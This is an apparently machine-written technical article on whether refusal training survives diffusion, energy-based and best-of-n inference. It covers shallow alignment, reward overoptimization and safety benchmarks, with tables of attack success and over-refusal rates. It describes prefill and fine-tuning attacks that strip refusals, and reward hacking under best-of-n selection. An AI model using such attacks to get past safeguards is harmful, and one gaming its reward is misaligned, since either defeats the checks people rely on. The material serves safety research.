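# Does safety training carry over to AI systems that optimize their outputs at inference time?

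## How the systems produce an output, and what safety training changes in them

After pretraining a language model on large amounts of text, developers use safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests and prefer acceptable answers. They designed most safety training methods for models that write a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some newer systems instead start with noise and refine it into text over several passes. Others adjust an answer until a trained network assigns it a low number, or write many answers and keep the one that another network rates highest. Whether a refusal learned under one of these procedures survives under another depends on what each procedure computes and which of the system's parameters the training changed.

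### Four inference procedures

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. Suppose a user asks how to break into someone's house, and the response will open with either "I cannot help" or "Sure, here is how".

Under autoregressive sampling, the network reads the request and the response so far, then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the network runs again. The probability of a whole response y to a request x is the product p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and so on. After successful safety training, nearly all the probability at the first position of a response to a harmful request is on tokens that begin a refusal. Once the response begins "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is likely to follow. Each token is final once drawn, so an early error stays in the text and affects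 what follows, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*. If the sampler draws "Sure", the model can still switch to refusing a sentence later, but it predicts every later token from a context in which the answer has begun to comply.

A diffusion language model works on many positions at once. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) scaled the masked variety to 8 billion parameters with LLaDA, described in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. In this variety, the response starts as a row of mask symbols of a preset length. In each denoising step, the network predicts a token for every masked position, using the text on both sides as context. The sampler keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again. Time runs from 1 (everything masked) to 0 (nothing masked), and a step from time t to time s re-masks a share s/t of the predictions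 on average. With eight tokens and four equal steps, the sampler keeps two of eight predictions in the first step, two of six in the second, and so on until no mask is left. In principle, the sampler should choose at random which predictions to keep, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to keep those with the highest confidence.

The sampler then commits predicted tokens, fixing them at their positions, in order of confidence, which need not be left to right. It may commit the word "window" in the middle of the response while the opening is still masked, and the opening then has to fit that word. Plain masked diffusion never changes a committed token. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute this to training, which contains no examples of revision, and they describe newer samplers that mask committed tokens again so that the network can predict them with more context. Parallel prediction can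 also produce errors like "she sell", because the network predicts each token without knowing which others will be chosen in the same pass.

Uniform-noise diffusion starts the response as random tokens from the vocabulary instead of masks. According to *One Block Ahead* (2026), every position holds real text that can be revised until it is committed. Google's DiffusionGemma works this way, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives the rule its sampler applies at each step. The sampler ranks positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. It accepts predictions from most to least certain, as long as the accepted entropies, excluding the largest, total no more than 0.1. It fills all other positions with fresh random tokens. It repeats the whole selection at the next step, so a "Sure" accepted early can disappear later. The text becomes final when the denoising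 run ends, after about 12 steps on average and at most 48, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

Both varieties usually write long responses in blocks from left to right, with diffusion inside each block. The three open model families that Kuleshov and colleagues compare use blocks of 16, 32 and 256 tokens. The model can use a finished block when writing later ones but cannot change it, so a long answer from a diffusion model is partly autoregressive too. Another form, continuous diffusion, represents tokens as vectors and adds Gaussian noise to them, as an image model does to pixels. Dieleman (2026) reports in *Continuous diffusion language models* that this form almost disappeared from language research after 2023 and is now returning.

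An energy-based model answers by finding an output with low energy, the energy being a number that a network assigns to an input and output together. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, connect this number to probability by the formula p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) adds up exp(−E) over every possible response. There are usually far too many responses to add up, but nobody needs Z to compare two candidates. Inference can draw samples from this distribution or look for its lowest point. Gradient descent does the latter. It starts from a candidate y₀, perhaps random noise, and repeats

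yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − η ∇E(x, yₖ),

where the gradient ∇E is taken with respect to the answer and η is a small step size. The network's weights stay as they are while the answer moves. Since there is no small step from "can" to "cannot", the candidate has to live in a continuous form, such as a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, until a last step turns it into tokens. All of it remains adjustable until the descent stops. For the burglary question, a safe result requires refusals to have lower energy than instructions, and it requires the descent to reach a refusal from wherever it began. A stray string of tokens with lower energy than either would also spoil the result. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), the unit that goes through this descent can be a single token, so a model can lower an energy at each position and still write from left to right.

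Search over candidates needs a generator and a way to rank its outputs. In best-of-n, the simplest version, the generator writes n complete responses, a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons to rate outputs) scores each one, and a program returns the one with the highest score. Tree search applies the same idea to unfinished responses, extending those that score well. Best-of-n does not change how each candidate is written, but drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one answers the burglary question. If the generator complies on average once in a hundred independent draws, a single sample is nearly always a refusal, but a batch of a hundred has a 63% chance of containing at least one compliant answer. The user sees a compliant answer only if the reward model gives one the highest score.

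The boundaries between these procedures are not sharp, so the name of a model's family is a poor guide to how strongly its inference optimizes a learned score. A reward and a negative energy are both learned scores, because a trained network computes them and inference is meant to raise them. A diffusion sampler need not have such a score. In its plain form it draws tokens to reproduce the distribution of its training text, and it maximizes nothing. The rule of keeping confident predictions already favors likely outputs. Guidance moves the sampler further toward optimization by multiplying the log-probability that the text has some desired property by a strength γ and adding the result to the model's own log-probabilities at each denoising step. An autoregressive model becomes part of an optimizer as soon as a program ranks its outputs. In Dai and Du's account of the whole field, the negative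 logarithms of an autoregressive model's token probabilities add up to an energy, and picking among samples, searching over partial solutions and refining a draft are all ways of lowering an energy. *The Diffusion Duality* (2025) treats autoregressive generation as diffusion that runs from left to right.

### What safety training alters

Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. In an autoregressive model, the loss is the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the refusal, so training raises the probability of each token in the refusal given the request and the tokens before it. Training on "I cannot help with that" teaches the model to say "I" after the request, "cannot" after "I", and so on. The examples don't show the model what to do after "Sure, here is how".

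A masked diffusion model learns differently from the same pair. Nie and colleagues leave the prompt intact, hide each response token with probability t, and train the network to fill in the hidden tokens, drawing a new t between 0 and 1 for each example. Applied to refusals, this loss would train the network on the same sentence with many different sets of tokens hidden, sometimes with the opening hidden and the end visible. The training changes the denoising predictions, which depend on whichever tokens are visible on either side.

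Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model rates highly. Two networks come out of this, and each holds part of what the comparisons taught. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate network. For a safe response y₊ and a harmful response y₋, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, write its loss as

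−log σ( τ [ log π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function and τ controls how far π may move from π₀. The loss falls when the safe response gains probability relative to the harmful one, compared with where both stood in the frozen copy.

DPO needs the probability of a complete response, which an autoregressive model gives exactly as the product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model can produce the same text by unmasking tokens in many different orders, so the exact probability is generally impractical to compute and developers have to estimate it. In an energy-based model, safety training would have to make the model assign lower energy to refusing harmful requests than to complying with them. In a best-of-n system, the reward model selects the output from n responses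 produced by the generator, so the system can return harmful text even if the generator usually refuses. A reward model that scores harmful text low can also screen the responses of a generator that had no refusal training, provided at least one of them is acceptable.

### Three senses of carrying over

Researchers who ask whether safety training "carries over" may be asking about any of three things. One is the reuse of trained weights with a different decoder. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion models, as Kuleshov and colleagues describe them, allow a clean test of this because a single set of weights supports both diffusion and autoregressive decoding. A tester can ask the burglary question with each decoder and attribute any difference to the decoder. The test is less clean when a model has been converted from one decoder to another. Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from the post-trained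 weights of Gemma 4, but the conversion took further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lost refusal could come from the new decoder or from the new training.

Developers can also reuse a training recipe without reusing the weights. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a diffusion model of up to 100 billion parameters that went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the same two stages an autoregressive model might go through. Its developers computed the fine-tuning loss only on masked tokens, and for DPO they replaced the probability of the response with a quantity defined over masked tokens. Only a safety test of the finished model can show whether the recipe produces refusals as firm as those it produces in an autoregressive model.

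In the remaining sense, inference maximizes the learned preference score. For example, a company might train a reward model to tune its chatbot, then use it to pick the best of a hundred answers to each question. The reward model's ratings have to be accurate on the answers the search finds, which may be quite unlike the answers people compared for its training. Neither the generator's weights nor its training recipe has to transfer.

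### How researchers measure safety

The usual test gives a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. HEx-PHI, a common benchmark in this literature, has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so another language model acts as judge. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and many later studies use Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that get an answer the judge labels harmful. Qi and colleagues use that term only for tests with an attack and call the share the harmfulness rate when there is no attack, but other authors use "attack success rate" for both.

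A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on such a test. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. They often use XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones. When Yu and colleagues applied an existing method that updates only "safety neurons" to Llama-3-8B, attack success fell to zero on two benchmarks, but the model also refused 86.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

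The choice of benchmark matters as much. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse by three methods and tested them on StrongREJECT (420 prompts across seven classes, from direct requests to role play and simple ciphers) and on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama Guard judged the answers to harmful prompts, while a search for stock refusal phrases counted over-refusals. For Gemma-2-9B they found these rates, in percent:

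| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Preference tuning (ORPO) | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

Fine-tuning with reasoning looks nearly as safe as preference tuning on StrongREJECT and rarely over-refuses, but it fails more than a third of the time on WildJailbreak. Comparing an autoregressive model with a diffusion model is therefore of little use unless both are tested on the same prompts and scored by the same judge. Even then, small differences may not be meaningful. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same model twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Studies that alter decoding can also make the model produce broken text. When Nguyen and colleagues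 intervened strongly on one internal component of a Llama model, it repeated single tokens or the question itself, and they could no longer measure attack success reliably.

### Shallow alignment

The best-known weakness of refusal in autoregressive models is that it can depend mostly on the first few tokens of the response. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time under plain sampling, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had learned from pretraining alone to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve most of its measured effect by changing only the first few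 tokens.

To test this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same 330 instructions and compared the safety-trained model's predictions at each token with those of its base model. The KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They call this shallow safety alignment. They attribute it to the training examples, because people do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. They also attribute it to reinforcement learning, where a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would do after one.

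A prefill attack exploits this by placing the first tokens of a harmful answer in the response before the model begins to generate. As the prefill grew longer, attack success on the safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning attacks also change the earliest tokens most. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

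All of this assumes that the model writes its opening first. A masked diffusion model can fix a token in the middle of the response while the beginning is still blank, and a uniform-noise model can overwrite its opening. Refusal that depends on the first few words might then stop working, or a harmful prefill might become less effective because later text no longer has to follow from it.

The training method affects how shallow safety training is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence covers particular models and attacks and does not show that all aligned models share one shallow structure. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a staged curriculum, and the curriculum models also resisted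 prefills better. A model's internal recognition of harm may extend further into a response than its safe behavior does. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the model's internal states made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless responses as the response went on, but the signal was clear only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, and was much weaker at the response's ordinary tokens.

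In 2026, Yu and colleagues searched three pretrained models for circuits that produce refusals. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a behavior. The researchers looked for sets of neurons that would refuse when working alone and whose removal would make the model comply, and they found such sets with under 1% of the parameters. Removing them raised the share of HarmBench requests that the untuned models answered harmfully from between 33% and 48% to between 88% and 91%. Removing equally many random neurons had much less effect. Because the search selected neurons for this outcome, the size of the increase is less informative than the existence of such a small set before any safety training. This fits the observation that it takes little to make a base model refuse. The circuits are not unique, however. Independent searches at a single stage of training found sets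 that overlapped by only 26%, and the circuit that the researchers followed through fine-tuning gradually gained and lost members.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that the training method influences where refusal is located in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest effect after plain fine-tuning was in a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions. After fine-tuning with reasoning, it was in a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and after preference tuning it was spread over several such blocks. The preference runs used a different selection of examples, which may explain part of the difference. The location could matter when a model is converted to diffusion. Conversion lets positions within a block of text attend to text on both sides, which alters the input to attention heads most directly, so refusal that depends on a few heads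 may be more easily disrupted than refusal spread across feed-forward blocks. This is a conjecture, because both circuit studies covered only autoregressive models.

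## Theory: sampling from a tuned distribution and maximizing its score

The optimal distribution for preference tuning depends on the starting model and the reward, but not on the order in which a decoder writes tokens. Any procedures that sampled exactly from this distribution would therefore give harmful answers at the same rate. A procedure that searches for a high-scoring output may give them at a different rate, because it can return outputs that sampling almost never produces.

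### The optimum of preference tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a request x, let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y, r(x, y) the reward model's rating of that response, and b a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

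J(p) = (average of r(x, y) over responses from p) − b · KL(p ‖ p₀).

The KL divergence here is the average of log[p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)] over the same responses. The solution is

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x),

where Z(x) adds up the numerator over every possible response. To see why, solve this definition for the reward, which gives r = b log(p*/p₀) + b log Z, and put the result into J. The terms in log p₀ cancel, leaving

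J(p) = b log Z(x) − b · KL(p ‖ p*).

Only the second term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective has its only maximum at p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof and credits the result to earlier work. The DPO loss follows from the same equation, because subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same request cancels the term b log Z.

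Tuning multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(d/b), where d is the difference in their rewards. Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request half the time, and every compliant answer scores 4 points below every refusal. The tuned model then complies 1.8% of the time with b = 1 and 0.03% of the time with b = 0.5. The rate never reaches zero as long as rewards are finite and the starting model sometimes complies.

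The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior and exp(r/b) as the evidence, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They use this to separate two ways tuning can fail. The target p* may misrepresent what people want, or the trained model may approximate the target poorly.

Taking the negative logarithm of p* and dropping the constant turns the optimum into an energy:

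E(x, y) = −log p₀(y | x) − r(x, y)/b.

Dai and Du call this form a residual energy-based model, meaning a base distribution with a learned correction. The first term is high for text that the starting model would rarely produce, and the second is low for text that the reward model scores highly.

### Sampling, the most probable output and the highest reward

At inference time, a system can sample a response from p*, search for the response with the lowest E, or search for the response with the highest r. The response with the lowest E is the most probable output of p*. Searching for the highest r leaves out −log p₀, the term that kept outputs near the original model. A safety guarantee for sampling does not cover either search, although people may describe all three methods as using the preferences the model learned.

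How often a model refuses under sampling depends on the total probability of all its refusals, not on how probable any one of them is. If a model refuses 98% of the time and that probability is spread evenly over 10,000 wordings, each wording has a probability of 0.0098%. A single harmful string with a probability of 0.1% is then about ten times as likely as any one refusal. Sampling returns that string about once in a thousand answers, but an exact search for the most probable output returns it every time.

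The output with the highest reward may be neither a refusal nor the harmful string. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a string of gibberish the highest reward of any output, 10 points above the refusals, and the starting model would write that string once in a trillion responses. With b = 1 and a starting model that refuses half the time, p* gives the gibberish a probability of about one in 23 million. Sampling from p* then nearly always gives a refusal, searching for the most probable output gives the harmful string, and maximizing the reward gives the gibberish.

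Lowering the temperature gradually turns sampling into maximizing. Sampling complete responses at temperature T means raising each one's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. In the example, the harmful string has a probability of 0.1% at T = 1, 1% at T = 1/2 and 52% at T = 1/4, assuming the remaining 1.9% is spread over many much rarer strings. Chat systems apply temperature to one token at a time, which gives different numbers.

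The result reverses when refusals are templated. If a model assigns half its probability to one sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", a system that always returns the most probable output will refuse every time, while a sampler will still sometimes comply. Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases, so maximizing probability could be the safer choice for many of them. But a shared opening is not enough, because the search compares complete responses.

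Experiments in machine translation show that a model's most probable output can be rare among its samples. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, compared random samples from translation models with the result of beam search, an approximate search for the most probable translation. In the test domain for languages with little training data, the beam search result appeared among 1,000 samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of inputs. Earlier researchers had found that the most probable translation is often the empty string. Eikema and Aziz drew the empty string at least once in 1,000 samples for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test inputs, and for those inputs it appeared 1.2 times on average. They conclude that the most probable output has too little probability to represent what the model has learned. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis, agrees that critics should judge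 the whole distribution, but investigates the specific causes of bad most-probable outputs and ways to keep searching for the most probable output.

The penalty for diverging from p₀ also matters when the reward is accurate. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They argue that nobody would want a language model to produce only that response, even if it were the best one.

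Sampling from p* is hard, which gives designers a practical reason to maximize. A program would have to add up exp(r/b) over every possible continuation to draw one next token exactly, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A search for the lowest energy avoids this sum. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approximate sampler that works with both autoregressive and masked diffusion models. At several checkpoints, the sampler draws M candidate continuations from the starting model, completes each of them several times, and averages exp(r/b) over each candidate's completions. It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to its average.

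Li and colleagues prove a bound on the total variation distance between the sampler's outputs and p*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. This is useful for safety because if p* produces harmful answers 2% of the time and the distance is 1%, the sampler produces them at most 3% of the time. The bound shrinks as M grows and as the averages become more accurate, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially as rewards become large relative to b, so strong tuning could require very many candidates. The bound also concerns the p* built from a particular p₀, and an autoregressive model and a diffusion model with different starting distributions have different optima even under the same reward.

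### Autoregressive models as energy-based models

Just as an autoregressive model's token probabilities define an energy, any energy-based model of responses has an autoregressive counterpart with the same distribution. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give the exact conversion. Write the negative energy of a response as a sum of contributions c(s, w), one for each token w given the text s before it. (If the energy does not split up naturally, the last token can carry all of it.) The autoregressive model needs a score q(s, w) for choosing w as the next token, and the right score is

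q(s, w) = c(s, w) + log Σ exp q(s + w, w′),

where the sum runs over every token w′ that could follow. The second term disappears when w ends the response. Elsewhere it depends on the scores of later tokens, which depend on those after them, so it summarizes the value of every possible continuation.

In the earlier example, suppose that all 10,000 refusals begin with "I" and only the harmful string begins with "Sure". If each refusal has an energy of 0, the harmful string has an energy of −2.3 because it is ten times as probable. The score for "I" combines all the refusals and comes to log 10,000 = 9.2, while the score for "Sure" is 2.3. This gap of 6.9 gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1%, as before. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each position, starts with "I" and ends in a refusal. A search for the lowest energy returns the harmful string. The two models define the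 same distribution, but the usual methods of finding a high-probability answer from them give different answers here.

The equivalence therefore has no bearing on whether refusals survive a change of inference procedure. It also gives little indication of how easily a network of practical size could learn either form. Converting an autoregressive model to an energy takes a number of operations proportional to the response length, but the reverse conversion takes a number exponential in that length. Blondel and colleagues show that when a network only approximates the right scores, the KL divergence between the two models is at most 2T times the largest error in any score, where T is the maximum length. For an error of 0.001 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, this bound is 2 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Their experiments confirmed the equivalence on tiny models for which they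 could compute Z exactly. They also note that an energy network can read the whole response, while an autoregressive network has to predict the value of all continuations from the text so far.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n is easier to analyze, because its output distribution has a simple formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the generator scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the procedure returns y with probability

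F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

assuming no two responses have the same score. This is the chance that all n draws score at or below y, minus the chance that all of them score below it.

If a harmful output of probability p has the highest score, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a class of harmful outputs with total probability q scores below all other outputs, the formula becomes qⁿ, because best-of-n returns one of them only when every draw comes from that class. The table gives both cases and one in between, where 1% of draws score higher than the harmful output.

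| n | KL bound, in nats | Harmful output (0.01%) ranked first | Same output with 1% of draws above it | Harmful class (2%) ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.000016% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 0.14% | under 10⁻²⁰% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% | 0.37% | under 10⁻²⁰% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 0.0004% | under 10⁻²⁰% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | under 10⁻²⁰% | under 10⁻²⁰% |

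So the same increase in n can almost eliminate a common kind of harm and make a rare one the usual result. The effect depends on how the score ranks rare outputs. An ordinary safety test on a few hundred single samples would probably miss an output with a probability of 0.01%.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the quality of the returned answer can change as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The middle case in the table is an example of the last pattern. The paper's theorem that any bounded measure of quality changes direction at most once is too general. Suppose harmful outputs occupy the range between the 85th and 90th percentiles of the score and also the top 0.01%. By the formula above, best-of-n returns a harmful output 5% of the time at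 n = 1, 15% at n = 10, 1% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 10,000, so the rate changes direction twice. A developer who saw the improvement between n = 10 and n = 100 could not safely assume that it would continue.

The KL column in the table is log n − (n − 1)/n. Many earlier papers treated this expression as the exact divergence between best-of-n and its generator, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit. The bound is close when the n draws are unlikely to include duplicates, but it can be very loose for a model that usually repeats one stock refusal.

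A small KL divergence is weak protection against rare harm. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 10%, and scaling down everything else evenly, produces a divergence of only 1.06 nats. Best-of-16 may have a larger divergence, but it can return a harmful output at most 16 times as often as the generator writes one, because its answer is always one of 16 draws. This limit holds however bad the reward model is. A procedure that edits an output step by step toward a higher score has no such limit, because it can reach text that the generator would never have written.

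Best-of-n is also close to sampling from a version of p*, provided the number of draws is random. In a method that Khalaf and colleagues call Best-of-Poisson, a program draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and generates that many candidates. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence from the generator exceeds the optimum's by at most 0.007 nats at the same average reward. Replacing each rating with its percentile makes rewards uniform, but the optimum for percentiles can differ a lot from the optimum for raw ratings.

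### Coverage and errors in the reward

The rating that a system optimizes is a proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for is the true reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much true reward a system can obtain from a proxy with a known average error. The paper defines ε² as the average squared difference between the two rewards over the starting model's responses to a given prompt. Both rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R.

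The other quantity in their analysis is coverage, which measures how likely the starting model already is to produce the desired responses. Let g be a better distribution that the system should match. The coverage coefficient C is the average of g(y | x)/p₀(y | x) over responses drawn from g, and a lower C means better coverage. If g is the starting model restricted to acceptable answers, and these make up a share a of the starting model's output, then C = 1/a. For example, a model that answers acceptably 1% of the time has C = 100.

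Huang and colleagues first prove a limit on every method that works by drawing and rating samples. For any such method and any coefficient of at least 16, there is a case in which it falls short of g by at least ¼√(Cε²). For best-of-n, they show that the shortfall is at most

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²),

up to a constant factor, once n is large enough relative to C. The first term falls as n grows, because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second term rises. Since best-of-n can make any response at most n times as likely as before, it can multiply the average squared error by at most n, and √(nε²) is the corresponding error in the reward itself.

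If the reward model overrates the table's harmful output, which has a probability of 0.01%, by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rates everything else correctly, then ε is 0.01. That looks like a very accurate reward model. The second term is 0.04 at n = 16, but it reaches 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000. The bound is pessimistic here, since the harmful output comes back only 0.16% of the time at n = 16. But Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall does grow like √(nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. The best n depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and which a developer usually doesn't know.

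Their alternative replaces the exponential in p* with a straight line. Each response gets the weight p₀(y | x) · max(0, (r − λ)/b), where λ makes the weights add up to 1. Raising a rating from λ + b to λ + 10b multiplies the weight by 10, while exp(r/b) would multiply it by about 8,100, so a single overrated output has much less influence. For any fixed b, drawing more samples never pushes performance below the guaranteed level, and with the right b the method matches the ¼√(Cε²) limit up to a constant. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes this as a pessimistic strategy designed to prevent reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises but the true reward does not.

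These results assume good coverage and a small error on the starting model's own responses. They don't bound the error in ratings of text that the starting model almost never writes, which a direct search for high reward may find.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How well the KL penalty limits the harm from a bad reward depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If U is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero.

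The construction shifts a little probability to extremely overrated outputs. Suppose the starting model produces outputs with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³. Raising their total probability to 10/t adds about 10 or more to the average proxy reward, since each scores at least t. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.002 at t = 100,000. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays near 10 nats as t grows. If the true reward is light-tailed, a divergence near zero also keeps its average near the starting model's, even though the average proxy reward is much higher.

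This proves that such distributions exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely let the divergence grow. A finite set of possible texts has a highest reward, so the distribution of rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The result therefore applies to language models only when the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

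A similar result holds for selecting outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. If the proxy's errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to that of unselected ones. Selection makes outputs more harmful than random samples only if high ratings favor harmful text.

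If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound. This result requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right except on middling outputs, where it adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance 4. Although this noise is light-tailed, nearly all of the very highest ratings go to middling outputs with large positive noise, so selecting for high ratings does not improve true quality in the limit. They suggest that this general kind of dependence explains the reward hacking that others have measured.

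Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of two open reward models. Ratings of sampled text looked light-tailed in most tests, though one set of random token sequences gave an ambiguous result. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, would rate highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave it a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². If a policy used this sequence 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 while its KL divergence rose by 13.35 nats, so a KL penalty of ordinary strength would rule it out. A search that maximizes the reward alone has no such penalty, and would select this sequence over any sensible answer with a lower rating.

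## Experiments on picking the best of many samples

Whether more samples make best-of-n better or worse depends on how the reward model ranks the generator's rarest answers. To measure this, researchers need the true reward of thousands of answers to each prompt. Human ratings on that scale are too expensive, so most experiments use a second, larger reward model instead.

### Experiments with a known true reward

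Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the ratings of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used the gold model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used each proxy to pick the best of n responses from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, and rated the winners with the gold model.

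As n grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward with a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the generator, computed as log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain over a single sample is then

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly errors in the proxy use it up. The gain is largest at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. That is a long way in terms of n. If the peak were at n = 32, the whole gain would be gone at about n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well.

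Larger proxies did better, and β fell smoothly as their parameter count grew, so the researchers could predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller generator's.

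Gao and colleagues ran the same test with reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights to raise the proxy reward. Here the results fit the curve d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did, both to reach its peak and to go past it. The researchers conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

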